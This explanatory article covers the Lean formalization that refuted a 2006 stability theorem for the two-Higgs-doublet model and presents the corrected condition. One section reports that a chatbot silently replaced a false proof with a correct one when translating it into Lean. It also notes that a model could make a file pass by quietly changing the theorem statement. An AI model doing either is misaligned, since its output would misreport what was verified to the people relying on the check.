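The mistake is therefore the same reversal of `∃` and `∀` as in the previous example, applied to rays. By the one-variable rule, condition C is equivalent to "for every k there is a c that works for all K0". Stability requires a single c that works for all k and all K0. The two are easy to confuse in prose, especially when thinking about what V does far out along each ray, but Lean doesn't accept a proof of the first as a proof of the second.

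Finished Lean code does not include failed proof attempts, so it does not show which step first made Tooby-Smith doubt the theorem. Failing to prove the theorem would not have refuted it, since he might have missed an argument, so he needed a counterexample.

### Reading the final lemma

The lemma `forall_reduced_exists_not_potentialIsStable` records the refutation. Its statement is longer than the definition of stability but uses mostly the same symbols.

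| Lean | In words |
|---|---|
| `∃ P,` | There are parameters P such that |
| `¬ PotentialIsStable P` | the potential is not stable |
| `∧ (∀ k : EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 3),` | and, for every k made up of three real numbers, |
| `‖k‖ ^ 2 ≤ 1 →` | if k lies in the solid ball of radius 1, then |
| `0 ≤ quarticTermReduced P k` | J4(k) is at least zero |
| `∧ (quarticTermReduced P k = 0 →` | and, if J4(k) is zero, then |
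| `0 ≤ massTermReduced P k))` | J2(k) is at least zero |

The new symbols are `¬` for "not", `∧` for "and", and `→` for "implies". The first row doesn't state the type of P, but Lean infers it because `PotentialIsStable` applies only to parameters of the 2HDM. `Fin 3` supplies three labels for the coordinates of k. The labels start from zero, so `k 0` in the code is k1 on paper and `k 1` is k2. The proof comes after the statement, and readers who only want to know what Lean has confirmed can skip it.

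The last three rows reword condition C, which requires that J4 is positive, or that J4 is zero and J2 is at least zero. The two versions agree for every sign of J4. If J4 is positive, both hold whatever J2 is. If J4 is zero, both require J2 to be at least zero, and if J4 is negative, both fail. Lean cannot make this comparison, because the 2006 version exists only in a journal article.

The lemma refutes condition C as a test of stability, but Tooby-Smith did not formalize Theorem 1 of the 2006 paper. His argument does not use the functions f and g or the list of u values. He reasoned in prose that Theorem 1 restates condition C and must fail with it, and judged that formalizing this step would add little. For the marginal case, he proved a replacement for condition C with a uniform bound, and Lean checked that proof too.

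### Does the Lean statement match the paper?

People who formalized a theorem used to spend so long on it that they usually knew every definition. Formalizing Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines. In 2026 AI made this work much faster. Hales reports that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September, took 11 days and came to 13 million lines. No person reads 13 million lines, so mathematicians began to argue about what such a proof establishes.

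Few dispute that someone has to check that the Lean statement matches the intended one. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, therefore advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean, which takes much less time than learning to write proofs in it. Their group practised with a game in which a language model translated a theorem into Lean twice, once correctly and once with a subtle error, and the players had to find the error.

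Some errors of this kind are hard to see. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives one correct and two faulty Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a highest value. The first faulty version omits the requirement that the set be nonempty. It is false, because the empty set is compact and a function has no highest value on it, so any attempt to prove it would fail. The second reverses "there exists" and "for all", so that for each point there only has to be some point where the function is at least as high. This is trivially true, because both can be the same point. Lean would accept a proof of it, and the file would appear to contain the real theorem.

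In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raised a different objection, about proofs, in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. They gave a chatbot a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1 and asked it to write the proof in Lean. The false proof used the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of the correct (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factorization. Anyone who saw only that the file passed the check might have concluded that the original proof was right.

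Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up. One lemma in the written version bounds a solution and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result is weaker, because it needs m + 5, and has a different proof. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they object that the code does not verify the written proof.

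Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, reached a similar conclusion about that proof's 13 million lines. The final statement is the right one, but some intermediate results cover only the special cases the proof needs, and others use different definitions from the papers they come from. None of the differences he examined was a mathematical error in the papers or the code.

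Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no general method can solve the problem. Mathematical prose is ambiguous, and they show that resolving its ambiguities can be harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can do that for every program. The result limits machines that must translate every possible text, but a physicist can still read two lines of Lean and recognize the definition of a lower bound.

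The amount there is to read varies widely. The Xena post on Lean checking describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. In other cases the statement is readable but is not the main result. Of 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code in October, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper.

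Tooby-Smith's lemma is at the easy end of this range. It depends on a few short definitions, and the remaining concepts, such as real numbers and vectors, come from Mathlib. Physics can add a difficulty because, as Koppens notes, the formal version must also capture the physical meaning of the source. Here that meaning is that the energy has a lower limit, which the definition expresses directly.

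The two kinds of mismatch would have affected the 2006 paper differently. If the theorem had been true and only its proof faulty, a language model could have supplied a correct proof, as the chatbot did for the cubic, and the fault might have stayed hidden. Because the theorem is false, a model could have produced a file that passes only by changing the statement, for example by leaving out the marginal case. A reader who did not compare the file with the paper might then have thought the paper was confirmed.

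Tooby-Smith did not use AI extensively. He wanted the paper's own claim in the library, so silently changing the statement would have defeated his purpose. In his November slides, he contrasts "fast and furious" formalizations, which he likens to little paths through a forest, with the slower work of building a standard library such as Physlib, which he likens to building roads. He sees a use for both, but expects people to lose trust in the quick ones if no standard library supports them.

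### Could Lean itself be wrong?

Even if a statement is correctly written in Lean, readers have to trust the kernel, the program that checks its proof. A bug that lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement is called a soundness bug. One is enough to make any statement provable, because everything follows from a contradiction. Several soundness bugs were found between July and September 2026, many of them with the help of AI.

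On 22 July the developers released a version of Lean that fixed a bug Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting the bug required a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already get a bad proof accepted in cruder ways.

The next one attracted more attention. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean accepted. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's file exploited a gap in Lean's kernel, which failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions, so it was not a real disproof. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported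 the bug. De Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers had a fix within an hour and released it the same day.

Lean users can guard against such faults by also running a proof through a second, independently written checker. The main one, nanoda, did inspect the part that the official kernel skipped. But the false disproof also got past a week-old copy of nanoda, because the file exploited an unrelated bug in that copy as well as the one in Lean. Nanoda's maintainers had already fixed their bug when the Lean one was reported. De Moura concludes that a second checker still helps, since an attacker needs a separate bug in each program, but that users must keep both up to date.

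OpenAI's Daniel Selsam then used the company's internal models to search for more. The Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), published on 14 September, describe three further bugs that made it possible to prove a contradiction, all fixed in that version. In one, the result of the kernel's check that two expressions are equal could depend on which checks it had run before. In another, the kernel sometimes treated a proposition as ordinary data, and nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too. The third involved overflowing a counter and required at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

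Lean has also had faults outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, presented a few lines of Lean that seemed to prove the theorem. The code used a text-handling function whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition. The proof worked only if the user let Lean trust compiled code, and Lean lists that extra assumption when someone asks which axioms a theorem depends on. The developers fixed the mismatch within five days of the report.

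These bugs were programming mistakes, and the logic that the programs implement is more trustworthy. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate ordinary set theory into a type theory of the kind Lean uses, and how to translate a version of that type theory back into set theory with some additional axioms. So a mathematician who trusts set theory with those axioms has little reason to worry about the type theory.

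Tooby-Smith posted his paper in March, months before anyone reported these bugs, and the version of Lean he used probably contained some of them. They are still very unlikely to have affected his result. The September bugs require deliberately constructed input, and the Lean Language Reference says that they matter for proofs from untrusted sources rather than for people checking their own code. The two July bugs require special programs that bypass Lean's usual checks. Tooby-Smith was writing ordinary definitions and proofs, and he had expected the theorem to be true.

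### Checking the disproof without Lean

For the disproof, none of this matters much, because anyone can check the counterexample by hand. Since |φ1 − φ2|² equals K0 − K1, its potential is K2 + (K0 − K1)², and its reduced functions are

J2(k) = k2 and J4(k) = (1 − k1)².

J4 is never negative, and in the ball it is zero only at k = (1, 0, 0), where J2 is also zero. So the potential satisfies condition C. To see that V has no lower limit, take k = (cos θ, −sin θ, 0) for a small positive angle θ. The lowest value of V along that ray, −J2²/(4J4), is −(1 + cos θ)/(4(1 − cos θ)), which decreases without limit as θ shrinks to zero.

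The step that Tooby-Smith left in prose is just as easy to check. For this potential, Theorem 1 gives u = 0 and u = 2, with f(0) = 0 and f(2) = 4. Since f(0) is zero and 0 is an eigenvalue of E, the third step of the procedure is to compute g(0) − |ξ⊥|√f′(0), and both terms are zero. Theorem 1 therefore classifies the potential as "marginally stable", although it has no lower limit.

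## The corrected condition and how to apply it

Condition C gives every ray a lower limit of its own, but stability needs one limit that works for all rays. Tooby-Smith's replacement supplies this with a single extra number. A potential V is stable if and only if there is a constant M such that, for every k with |k| ≤ 1,

J4(k) ≥ 0, and J2(k)² ≤ M·J4(k) wherever J2(k) is negative.

M can differ from one potential to another, but it has to be the same for all k.

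Where J4 is zero, the bound requires J2 to be nonnegative, so the new condition implies condition C. It also restricts J2 near a zero of J4, where J2 can be negative by at most a fixed multiple of the square root of J4.

### Why the bound is equivalent to stability

The proof completes the square, as in the one-variable rule. Suppose that a suitable M exists, and take any k and any K0 ≥ 0. If J2(k) is at least zero, both terms of V = K0·J2(k) + K0²·J4(k) are nonnegative, and so is V. If J2(k) is negative, its square is positive, so the bound forces J4(k) to be positive too. Then

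V ≥ −J2(k)²/(4J4(k)) ≥ −M/4.

So V never drops below −M/4, whatever the fields.

For the other direction, suppose that V never drops below c. Since V is zero when the fields vanish, c is at most zero. The one-variable rule shows that J4 is nonnegative everywhere, and positive wherever J2 is negative. For any k where J2 is negative, V is lowest along the corresponding ray at K0 = −J2/(2J4), where it equals −J2²/(4J4). This minimum is at least c, so J2² ≤ −4c·J4, and M = −4c works for every k.

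The proof also shows that the smallest M that works is four times the depth to which V falls below zero. For the earlier example with J4(k) = 4 + 4k1 + |k|² and J2(k) = 6k1, the lowest value of V is −9 and the smallest M is 36. Tooby-Smith writes 4c for M, so the smallest c that works is the depth itself. His condition no longer involves K0, which leaves three real variables to check instead of four, and he considers it the best simplification known.

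### The repair in the 2006 paper

The 2006 authors published their *Correction* in July 2026. In the corrected text of *Stability and symmetry breaking in the general two-Higgs-doublet model*, they thank Tooby-Smith in a footnote for pointing out "a missing condition for the stability in the marginal case" and say that the error affects only that case.

Maniatis and colleagues keep their division into strong, weak and marginal potentials, but the marginal case now needs a further test. A marginal potential is stable if and only if there is a single positive constant for which J2² ≤ constant × J4 at every k where J4 is positive and J2 is negative. They call this constant C, but it is unrelated to condition C. Their proof also uses the lowest value of V along each ray.

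Theorem 1 changes only in the last outcome of its third step, which previously classified a potential as marginally stable. In the corrected version, the marginal case "is not decided by this criterion alone", and the text refers to the bound. The sentence after the theorem still describes a "complete characterisation" of stability, which is true only if the bound is included.

One use of "marginally stable" is still correct, for potentials with no quartic part and ξ0 = |ξ|. In that case, J4 is zero everywhere and J2 is never negative, so V = K0·J2 is never negative either.

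The two repairs look different, because Tooby-Smith has one condition for all potentials and the 2006 authors apply the bound only in the marginal case. But the corrected paper also gives a compact version: for every k, either J4 and J2 are both at least zero, or J2² ≤ C·J4, with one positive constant C for all k. This is Tooby-Smith's condition in other words. Where J2 is negative, the first alternative is unavailable, so the bound must hold. Where J2 is zero or positive, both versions require only that J4 be nonnegative, since the second alternative also forces J4 to be at least zero. (Tooby-Smith allows M to be zero and the compact version does not, but a constant that works can always be made larger.)

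The case-by-case version also agrees. Strong and weak potentials are stable, so they satisfy the bound by the equivalence just proved. In the marginal case, J2 is never negative where J4 is zero, so the points where J2 is negative are exactly those where the 2006 paper applies its bound.

### Testing a potential

Someone with a particular 2HDM potential can proceed as follows.

1. Write V in terms of K0 and k, read off J2 and J4, and find the lowest value of J4 on the ball, using f and the list of u values. If it is positive, V is stable. If it is negative, V is unstable.
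2. If the lowest value is exactly zero, find the lowest value of J2 at the points where J4 is zero. If it is positive, V is stable. If it is negative, V is unstable.
3. If that value is also exactly zero, look at the ratio J2²/J4 at the points where J2 is negative. If the ratio stays below some number, V is stable. If it can become arbitrarily large, V is unstable.

In the third step, the ratio can grow without limit only near a common zero of J2 and J4. J2 is bounded on the ball, so J4 must approach zero. At the limiting point J2 is zero or negative, and the second step has already excluded negative values.

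Tooby-Smith's counterexample, with J2(k) = k2 and J4(k) = (1 − k1)², reaches the third step because both functions vanish at (1, 0, 0). On the surface of the ball with k3 = 0 and k2 negative, k2² equals 1 − k1², and the ratio is

(1 − k1²)/(1 − k1)² = (1 + k1)/(1 − k1).

At k1 = 0.99 this is 199, so V falls to about −50 along that ray. At k1 = 0.9999 it is 19,999 and V falls to about −5,000. No M is large enough, so the potential is unstable.

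The earlier marginal potential, with J4(k) = k3² and J2(k) = 1 − k1 + k3, also reaches the third step. Since 1 − k1 is never negative on the ball, J2 can be negative only if k3 is, and then |J2| is at most |k3|. So J2² ≤ J4 wherever J2 is negative, and M = 1 works, which gives the same lower limit as before, −1/4.

V never reaches −1/4, though. Written in the K's, V is (K0 − K1) + K3 + K3². To equal −1/4 it would need both K3 = −1/2 and K0 = K1, but K0 = K1 forces K3 to be zero. With K3 = −1/2 and K2 = 0, V can approach −1/4 as K1 grows. The energy is therefore bounded below, but there is no lowest-energy state for empty space to be in.

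Ivanov and colleagues had noticed in 2018 that a polynomial can be bounded below without having a minimum. Their example is (xy − 1)² + y⁴, which approaches zero along the curve xy = 1 but never reaches it. They knew of no model with several Higgs-type fields that used this behavior, so they treated having a lower bound and having a minimum as equivalent. Maniatis and colleagues prove that V grows to infinity along every path to infinite fields if and only if it is strong or weak. A continuous function that grows this way has a minimum, so strong and weak potentials always have one. In the marginal case, a physicist who wants a vacuum has to require more than a lower bound.

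One can avoid the third step by requiring J2 to be positive at every zero of J4. Ivanov and colleagues describe this stricter requirement, under which the lower-degree terms must grow where the quartic part vanishes. *General two-order-parameter Ginzburg-Landau model with quadratic and quartic interactions* (2008) imposes the same requirement on a potential of the same form. The requirement is safe, but it rejects every marginal potential, including the stable ones.

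The second and third steps are difficult to carry out on a computer because they begin with a number that is exactly zero, and ordinary floating-point arithmetic cannot distinguish zero from a sufficiently small rounding error. Abu-Ajamieh (2026), in *Boundedness from below in the real Weinberg three-Higgs-doublet model*, handles the corresponding problem for three doublets with exact arithmetic on fractions, and notes that no algorithm can decide equality for arbitrary real inputs.

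Adding 10⁻⁸ to J4 in Tooby-Smith's counterexample makes J4 positive everywhere and the potential V stable in the strong sense, but the lowest value of V is then about −2,500, at K0 of about 350,000. As the added number shrinks to zero, the minimum gets deeper without limit and its location moves off to infinity. In the other example, by contrast, adding any positive number to J4 leaves V at or above −1/4.

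### Where condition C is enough

Most marginal potentials are stable, and we can say exactly which are not. The argument is in neither paper, so each step needs stating.

Suppose first that a potential satisfies condition C and that J4 is zero at some point p strictly inside the ball. This is a lowest point of J4, so the slope there is zero, and

J4(k) = (k − p)·E(k − p).

J4 is not negative in any direction from p, so E has no negative eigenvalues. If all its eigenvalues are zero, J4 vanishes everywhere, so condition C makes J2 nonnegative everywhere and no bound is needed. Otherwise, let λ be the smallest positive eigenvalue. We split k − p into a part a, along the directions that E sends to zero, and a part b perpendicular to them. Then J4(k) ≥ λ|b|².

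The next step is to find a zero of J4 close to k. The obvious candidate is p + a, but it may lie outside the ball, where condition C says nothing. Shortening a slightly solves this. Let r = 1 − |p| be the distance from p to the surface, take b to be non-zero, and set

t = |b|/(|b| + r) and z = p + (1 − t)a.

J4 is zero at z. The point z also lies on the segment from k to p − (r/|b|)b. Both ends of that segment are in the ball, the second because its distance from p is r, so z is in the ball too. Condition C then gives J2(z) ≥ 0. The distance from z to k is at most |b| + t|a|, which is at most (1 + 2/r)|b| because |a| cannot exceed 2. J2 changes by at most |ξ| per unit of distance, so wherever J2(k) is negative,

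J2(k)² ≤ |ξ|²(1 + 2/r)²|b|² ≤ M·J4(k), with M = |ξ|²(1 + 2/r)²/λ.

If b is zero, then J4(k) is zero and condition C already excludes a negative J2(k). So condition C implies stability whenever J4 has a zero inside the ball. The potential with J4(k) = k3² meets this requirement, since its J4 is zero at the centre of the ball. The formula gives M = 18 for this potential. The best value is 1, but any M is sufficient.

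The formula for M blows up as p approaches the surface, so suppose now that all the zeros of J4 are on the surface, and that J2 is zero at one of them, p. The Lagrange condition from the derivation of Theorem 1 says that Ep + η = up for some number u. Expanding J4 around p gives

J4(k) = (k − p)·A(k − p) − u(1 − |k|²), where A = E − u.

The number u cannot be positive, because J4 would then be negative just inside the ball. The last term is zero on the surface, which leaves (k − p)·A(k − p) ≥ 0 for every surface point k. The lines from p to other surface points cover every direction except those tangent to the ball at p, and the tangent directions are limits of the others. So A has no negative eigenvalues, and neither term of J4 is negative on the ball.

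If J4 has a second zero p′, the first term of J4 vanishes along the whole line through p and p′, part of which is inside the ball. The argument for interior zeros then applies to the first term alone, provided J2 is nonnegative at every zero of that term in the ball. Any such zero either lies on the surface, where J4 is also zero, or lies between two such surface points on a line parallel to the one through p and p′. J2 is linear and nonnegative at both surface points, so it is nonnegative between them. The argument therefore bounds J2² by a multiple of the first term, and J4 is at least as large as the first term.

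This leaves potentials for which J4 has exactly one zero in the ball, at a point p on the surface. Since J2(p) = 0, J2(k) equals ξ·(k − p). If ξ is perpendicular to every direction that A sends to zero, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds J2² by a multiple of (k − p)·A(k − p), so V is stable. The condition on ξ always holds in the ordinary case, where A sends no direction to zero.

Otherwise there is a direction w, of length 1, with Aw = 0 and ξ·w negative. It must be tangent to the ball at p, since a line from p along any other such direction would meet the surface again at a second zero. Now move from p along the surface towards w through a small angle θ. To leading order,

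J2 ≈ θ(ξ·w) and J4 ≈ (θ⁴/4)(p·Ap).

The factor p·Ap is positive, because otherwise J4 would be zero on a whole circle. J2²/J4 therefore grows like 1/θ² as θ approaches 0, so V is unstable. A function usually rises from its minimum like θ², but here J4 rises only like θ⁴ in a direction in which J2 falls like θ. Condition C fails as a test of stability only when this happens.

In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, p is (1, 0, 0), u is zero, and J2 = k2 falls along the tangent direction (0, −1, 0). A negative J2 alone would not have caused the failure. If the quartic part is still |φ1 − φ2|⁴ but the quadratic part is −|φ1 − φ2|², then J2 = k1 − 1, which is negative everywhere in the ball except at p. Yet J2² equals J4, so M = 1 works. With y = |φ1 − φ2|², the potential is y² − y, which is never below −1/4.

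### How special the failing potentials are

The fourteen parameters of a marginal potential must satisfy two equations: the minimum of J4 is zero, and the minimum of J2 over the zeros of J4 is also zero. An unstable marginal potential must satisfy two more. In the notation of Theorem 1, η must have no component along w, and f′(u) must be zero at an eigenvalue u of E. Randomly drawn parameters will almost never satisfy all four. Ivanov and colleagues also note that the main effect of quantum corrections is often to make the parameters vary with energy, so equations that hold at one energy need not hold at another.

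A symmetry can make some of the equations hold automatically by setting coefficients exactly to zero, but it can also prevent the failure. For example, suppose the whole 2HDM potential is unchanged when one doublet changes sign. This change reverses the signs of k1 and k2, so if J4 has only one zero, that zero must be (0, 0, 1) or (0, 0, −1). The tangent directions there involve only k1 and k2, while the symmetry allows J2 to depend only on k3. So J2 cannot decrease along w, and condition C is a correct test for this model.

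*Theoretical constraints on beyond Standard Model extensions of the Higgs potential* (2026) treats the borderline case of this model by looking at a single ray. With x and y for the suitably scaled sizes of the doublets, the potential is

V = ½(x − y)² − σ1x − σ2y,

and along the line x = y it reduces to −(σ1 + σ2)x. That rules out a positive σ1 + σ2. Checking the one line is enough here, because V also equals ½(x − y)² − σ1(x − y) − (σ1 + σ2)y, which is at least −σ1²/2 whenever σ1 + σ2 is zero or negative.

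### A condition without the constant M

The constant M is the obstacle to simplifying the stability condition further. Tooby-Smith left open whether this can be done and invited readers to add any progress to Physlib.

In principle, some condition on the fourteen parameters alone must exist. The stability condition consists of polynomial inequalities over the real numbers, preceded by "there exists" and "for all". Alfred Tarski showed in the 1940s that any such condition has an equivalent without those phrases. For example, when a is non-zero, "some real x satisfies ax² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² − 4ac ≥ 0. Tarski's procedure is far too slow to use. According to *Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition in Macaulay2* (2025), George Collins's method of 1975 made simple cases feasible, but its running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. The stability condition has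 eighteen variables (the fourteen parameters, M and the three components of k). To illustrate doubly exponential growth, 2 to the power 2¹⁸ has about 79,000 digits.

For two doublets, the derivation above gives a usable condition without that machinery. When Theorem 1 ends in the marginal case, the potential is unstable if some u on the list with f(u) = 0 is an eigenvalue of E, f′(u) = 0, and ξ⊥ is not zero, where ξ⊥ is the part of ξ along the eigenvectors for u. In every other marginal case it is stable. The condition involves f′(u) because f′(u) is the squared length of the part of k along those eigenvectors. When f′(u) is zero, the stationary points for u shrink to one point on the surface.

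The counterexample has u = 0, f′(0) = 0 and ξ⊥ = (0, 1, 0), so it is unstable. The potential with J4(k) = k3² has f′(0) = 1 and is stable. The new criterion would complete Theorem 1 with quantities that the theorem's users already compute. But the original theorem also looked complete before it was formalized, so the new criterion should be verified in Lean before anyone relies on it.

The question is harder with three doublets. The uniform bound still applies, because its proof needs only a size, a set of directions, and a potential with a quadratic and a quartic part. But the argument that removed M used straight lines through a ball, and the possible directions no longer fill one. Two 2026 papers on three-doublet models cite Tooby-Smith's result and avoid the marginal case.

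*Assessing boundedness from below* (Jurčiukonis, Lavoura and Milagre, 2026) requires the quartic part to be strictly positive. A footnote adds that if the quartic part is allowed to vanish, one must also check that the quadratic part is nonnegative wherever that happens, which "may be tricky". This extra requirement is the same as condition C if it is read as a full test, but the paper's results do not depend on it.

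In November, Abu-Ajamieh gave an exact test for the same model with real coefficients. The test finds the lowest value of the quartic part, for doublets of fixed total size, by comparing 28 candidate configurations, each found by solving a system of at most four linear equations. The whole potential is stable if that value is positive and unstable if it is negative, but the test doesn't settle the question if the value is zero.

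## How the error passed the authors, referees and readers

Neither the European Physical Journal C nor the four physicists appear to have published the referees' reports on the 2006 paper, and Tooby-Smith does not look into the review. He reports only that, as far as he could tell, nothing in the literature suggested that Theorem 1 was wrong. The first version of the preprint did not contain the mistake.

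### A strict inequality became a loose one

The May 2006 preprint of *Stability and symmetry breaking in the general two-Higgs-doublet model* has no Theorem 1 and no marginal case. It calls a potential stable if, for every k in the ball,

J4(k) > 0, or J4(k) = 0 and J2(k) > 0.

Condition C differs only in the last sign, which is ≥ instead of >. Maniatis and colleagues called the May condition "necessary and sufficient" because it is equivalent to V growing to infinity along every ray.

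The May condition accepts exactly the strong and weak potentials, and the compactness argument given earlier proves that all of these are stable. The May text justifies the condition one ray at a time, which leaves a gap in the reasoning, but the condition is still a safe test for a lower limit.

The strict inequality was also useful later in the May version, in the search for the lowest-energy state. At a stationary point of V, rescaling the fields slightly leaves V unchanged to first order, so V2 + 2V4 = 0 and V = −V4. If V4 were zero, V2 would be zero too, which would violate the strict inequality. So V is negative at every stationary point except the one where both fields vanish.

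The second version, dated 28 August 2006, defines stability as V being bounded from below. Under that definition, the May condition rejects some stable potentials. For example, it rejects V = |φ1 − φ2|⁴, which is never negative, because V is zero whenever φ1 = φ2. A condition that accepts this potential has to allow J2 to be zero where J4 is zero, which is probably why the authors relaxed the inequality. The result was condition C, which they again described as necessary and sufficient. Theorem 1 appeared in the same version.

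| Version | Requirement where J4 is zero | Accepts some unstable potentials? | Rejects some stable potentials? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2006 | J2 > 0 | no | yes |
| August 2006 | J2 ≥ 0 | yes | no |
| 2026 correction | J2 ≥ 0, plus the uniform bound in the marginal case | no | no |

The authors described the revised preprint as an extended version with corrected typos and added references, so a reader who had studied the May version had little reason to compare the two stability conditions.

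The May version has some visible mistakes. In its criteria for strong stability, the references to two equations are swapped, so one criterion requires solutions (k, u) of an equation that does not contain u. Anyone who tries to use that criterion will notice. The change from > to ≥ is harder to notice because the calculation can still be completed, although its result is wrong.

The journal received the manuscript on 6 July and published the paper online on 24 October, so the August preprint falls about halfway between. The dates don't establish whether a referee asked for the change or the authors made it on their own or after a comment from a colleague. The journal's page for *Stability and symmetry breaking in the general two-Higgs-doublet model* shows no date for a revised manuscript, and the text submitted in July may have been the May version or something closer to the August one.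 The referees could have seen the flawed condition from the start, only in a revision, or not at all.

### The authors' test cases could not reveal the error

Maniatis and colleagues checked their method against known models. One was a potential proposed by Gunion and others:

V = λ1(|φ1|² − v1²)² + λ2(|φ2|² − v2²)² + λ3(|φ1|² + |φ2|² − v1² − v2²)² + λ4(|φ1|²|φ2|² − |φ1†φ2|²) + λ5(R − r)² + λ6(I − s)² + λ7(R − r)(I − s).

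Here R and I are the real and imaginary parts of φ1†φ2, and r = v1v2 cos ζ and s = v1v2 sin ζ for some fixed angle ζ. In the May version, the authors derived that the quartic part is positive exactly when

λ1 + λ3 > 0, λ2 + λ3 > 0, and both λ4 and κ are greater than −2λ3 − 2√((λ1 + λ3)(λ2 + λ3)),

where κ = ½(λ5 + λ6 − √((λ5 − λ6)² + λ7²)). For a more specific potential, these inequalities reproduced a result that other physicists had published. The agreement is good evidence that the method finds the lowest value of J4 correctly. But every inequality here is strict, so the comparison tests only stability in the strong sense.

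Working out the marginal case of this model would not have revealed the error either, because condition C is correct for every potential of this form. The paper does not discuss this, but a short calculation shows it. Condition C can fail only if J4 has exactly one zero in the ball. The quartic part is unchanged when one doublet changes sign, so a single zero must be at k = (0, 0, 1) or (0, 0, −1), where one of the doublets vanishes.

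Suppose φ2 is zero. Then J4 = λ1 + λ3 and J2 = −2λ1v1² − 2λ3(v1² + v2²). If J4 is zero, then λ3 = −λ1 and J2 reduces to 2λ1v2², which is zero only if v2 or λ1 is zero.

- If v2 is zero, r and s are zero too. V then has no quadratic term that mixes the doublets, so J2 has no slope in the directions tangent to the ball.
- If λ1 is zero, λ3 is also zero, and near this point only the λ5, λ6 and λ7 terms can make J4 rise like θ² in a tangent direction. The same three terms supply the slope of J2. Since J4 is never negative, a direction in which they contribute nothing to J4 is also one in which they give J2 no slope.

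Either way, J2 cannot fall in a direction where J4 rises only like θ⁴, so V is stable. Exchanging the two doublets gives the same result for the other point.

The other test case was the minimal supersymmetric model. Its quartic part vanishes when the two doublets are aligned and equal in size, whatever their relative phase, so J4 has a circle of zeros on the surface of the ball. Condition C is correct whenever J4 has more than one zero, so this model could not have exposed the error either.

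### Why the argument was easy to believe

A referee who tested the claim on examples would probably have agreed with it. The ray-by-ray argument gives the right answer for all strong and weak potentials, for all potentials that fail condition C, and for most marginal ones. Tooby-Smith writes that "many readers would naively think" his counterexample stable. He did not survey readers, but the authors, who knew the subject well, accepted the same reasoning.

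Mathematicians know simpler functions that are bounded below along every straight line through the origin but not over the whole plane. One example is f(x, y) = (y − x²)² − x², which equals −x² along the parabola y = x² and so decreases without limit there. A reader who had this example in mind would have been suspicious of the step from rays to the whole potential. Tooby-Smith notes that looking only at rays is not always sufficient, and thanks Igor Ivanov for discussions of the point.

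Physicists also have a reason to spend little time on borderline cases. When the May version of the 2006 paper looks for the lowest-energy state, it openly neglects a case where a certain multiplier is exactly zero, because quantum corrections could easily move the stationary point. This is sensible in physics. A referee with the same habits may have checked the main cases and passed quickly over the borderline one, but without the referee reports this is a guess.

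### Why numerical checks did not find it

The rarity of the failing potentials is a stronger explanation because it does not depend on what anyone was thinking. Their parameters have to satisfy four equations exactly, so a random scan of models would almost certainly miss them.

Even with the counterexample in hand, random sampling gives a misleading picture. Its reduced functions are J2 = k2 and J4 = (1 − k1)², so V falls below −D along a ray exactly when

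−k2 > 2√D·(1 − k1).

This inequality holds on one side of a plane that passes through the point (1, 0, 0) and cuts a cap off the ball. If we choose a ray at random, with all directions in the eight-dimensional space of fields equally likely, k is spread evenly over the ball. The chance that the ray is suitable is therefore the cap's share of the ball's volume.

| V falls below | Share of rays |
|---|---|
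| −1 | about 1 in 124 |
| −10 | about 1 in 8,900 |
| −100 | about 1 in 857,000 |

Rays that reach ten times deeper are about a hundred times rarer. A physicist who tried 10,000 random rays would typically find a lowest value of around −10 and might take it for the minimum.

A program that follows the slope downhill would do better. Along the best path, V falls roughly like −0.75·K0^(2/3), and the slope does not flatten as the fields grow, so the program should keep moving to very large field values. The instability is therefore not especially hard to detect numerically once someone suspects this potential. But nobody had a reason to test it, and choosing parameters at random would not have produced it.

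### What a citation checks

Tooby-Smith calls the 2006 paper "widely cited", but a paper can be widely cited without its mistakes being noticed, because a citation often credits a method or an idea without relying on any particular theorem. For example, *Geometric picture of generalized-CP and Higgs-family transformations* (2010) credits the 2006 paper and an earlier work by Nagel with the first systematic use of the products of the fields (the K's of this account) to study stability and symmetry breaking. It also lists the 2006 paper in a group of at least ten related works. The credit is deserved despite the error. In 2018, Ivanov and colleagues credited the 2006 paper with the first algebraic algorithm for the general model, and they were also right about the method for the quartic part.

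A citation tests the theorem only if the person citing it proves it again, or applies it to a case where it fails and checks the answer against another calculation. Tooby-Smith points out, without giving a figure, that many authors need only the quartic part. Their work therefore never reaches the last outcome of the theorem's third step. Ivanov's stability test of September 2006 could not have contradicted Theorem 1 on the marginal case either, because it covers only stability in the strong sense.

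The number of citations is therefore weak evidence that the theorem had been checked. A thousand papers that use the method on ordinary potentials all test the same correct part of it. Unlike most readers, Tooby-Smith had to prove both directions of the claim for every potential, including those that nobody wanted to use.

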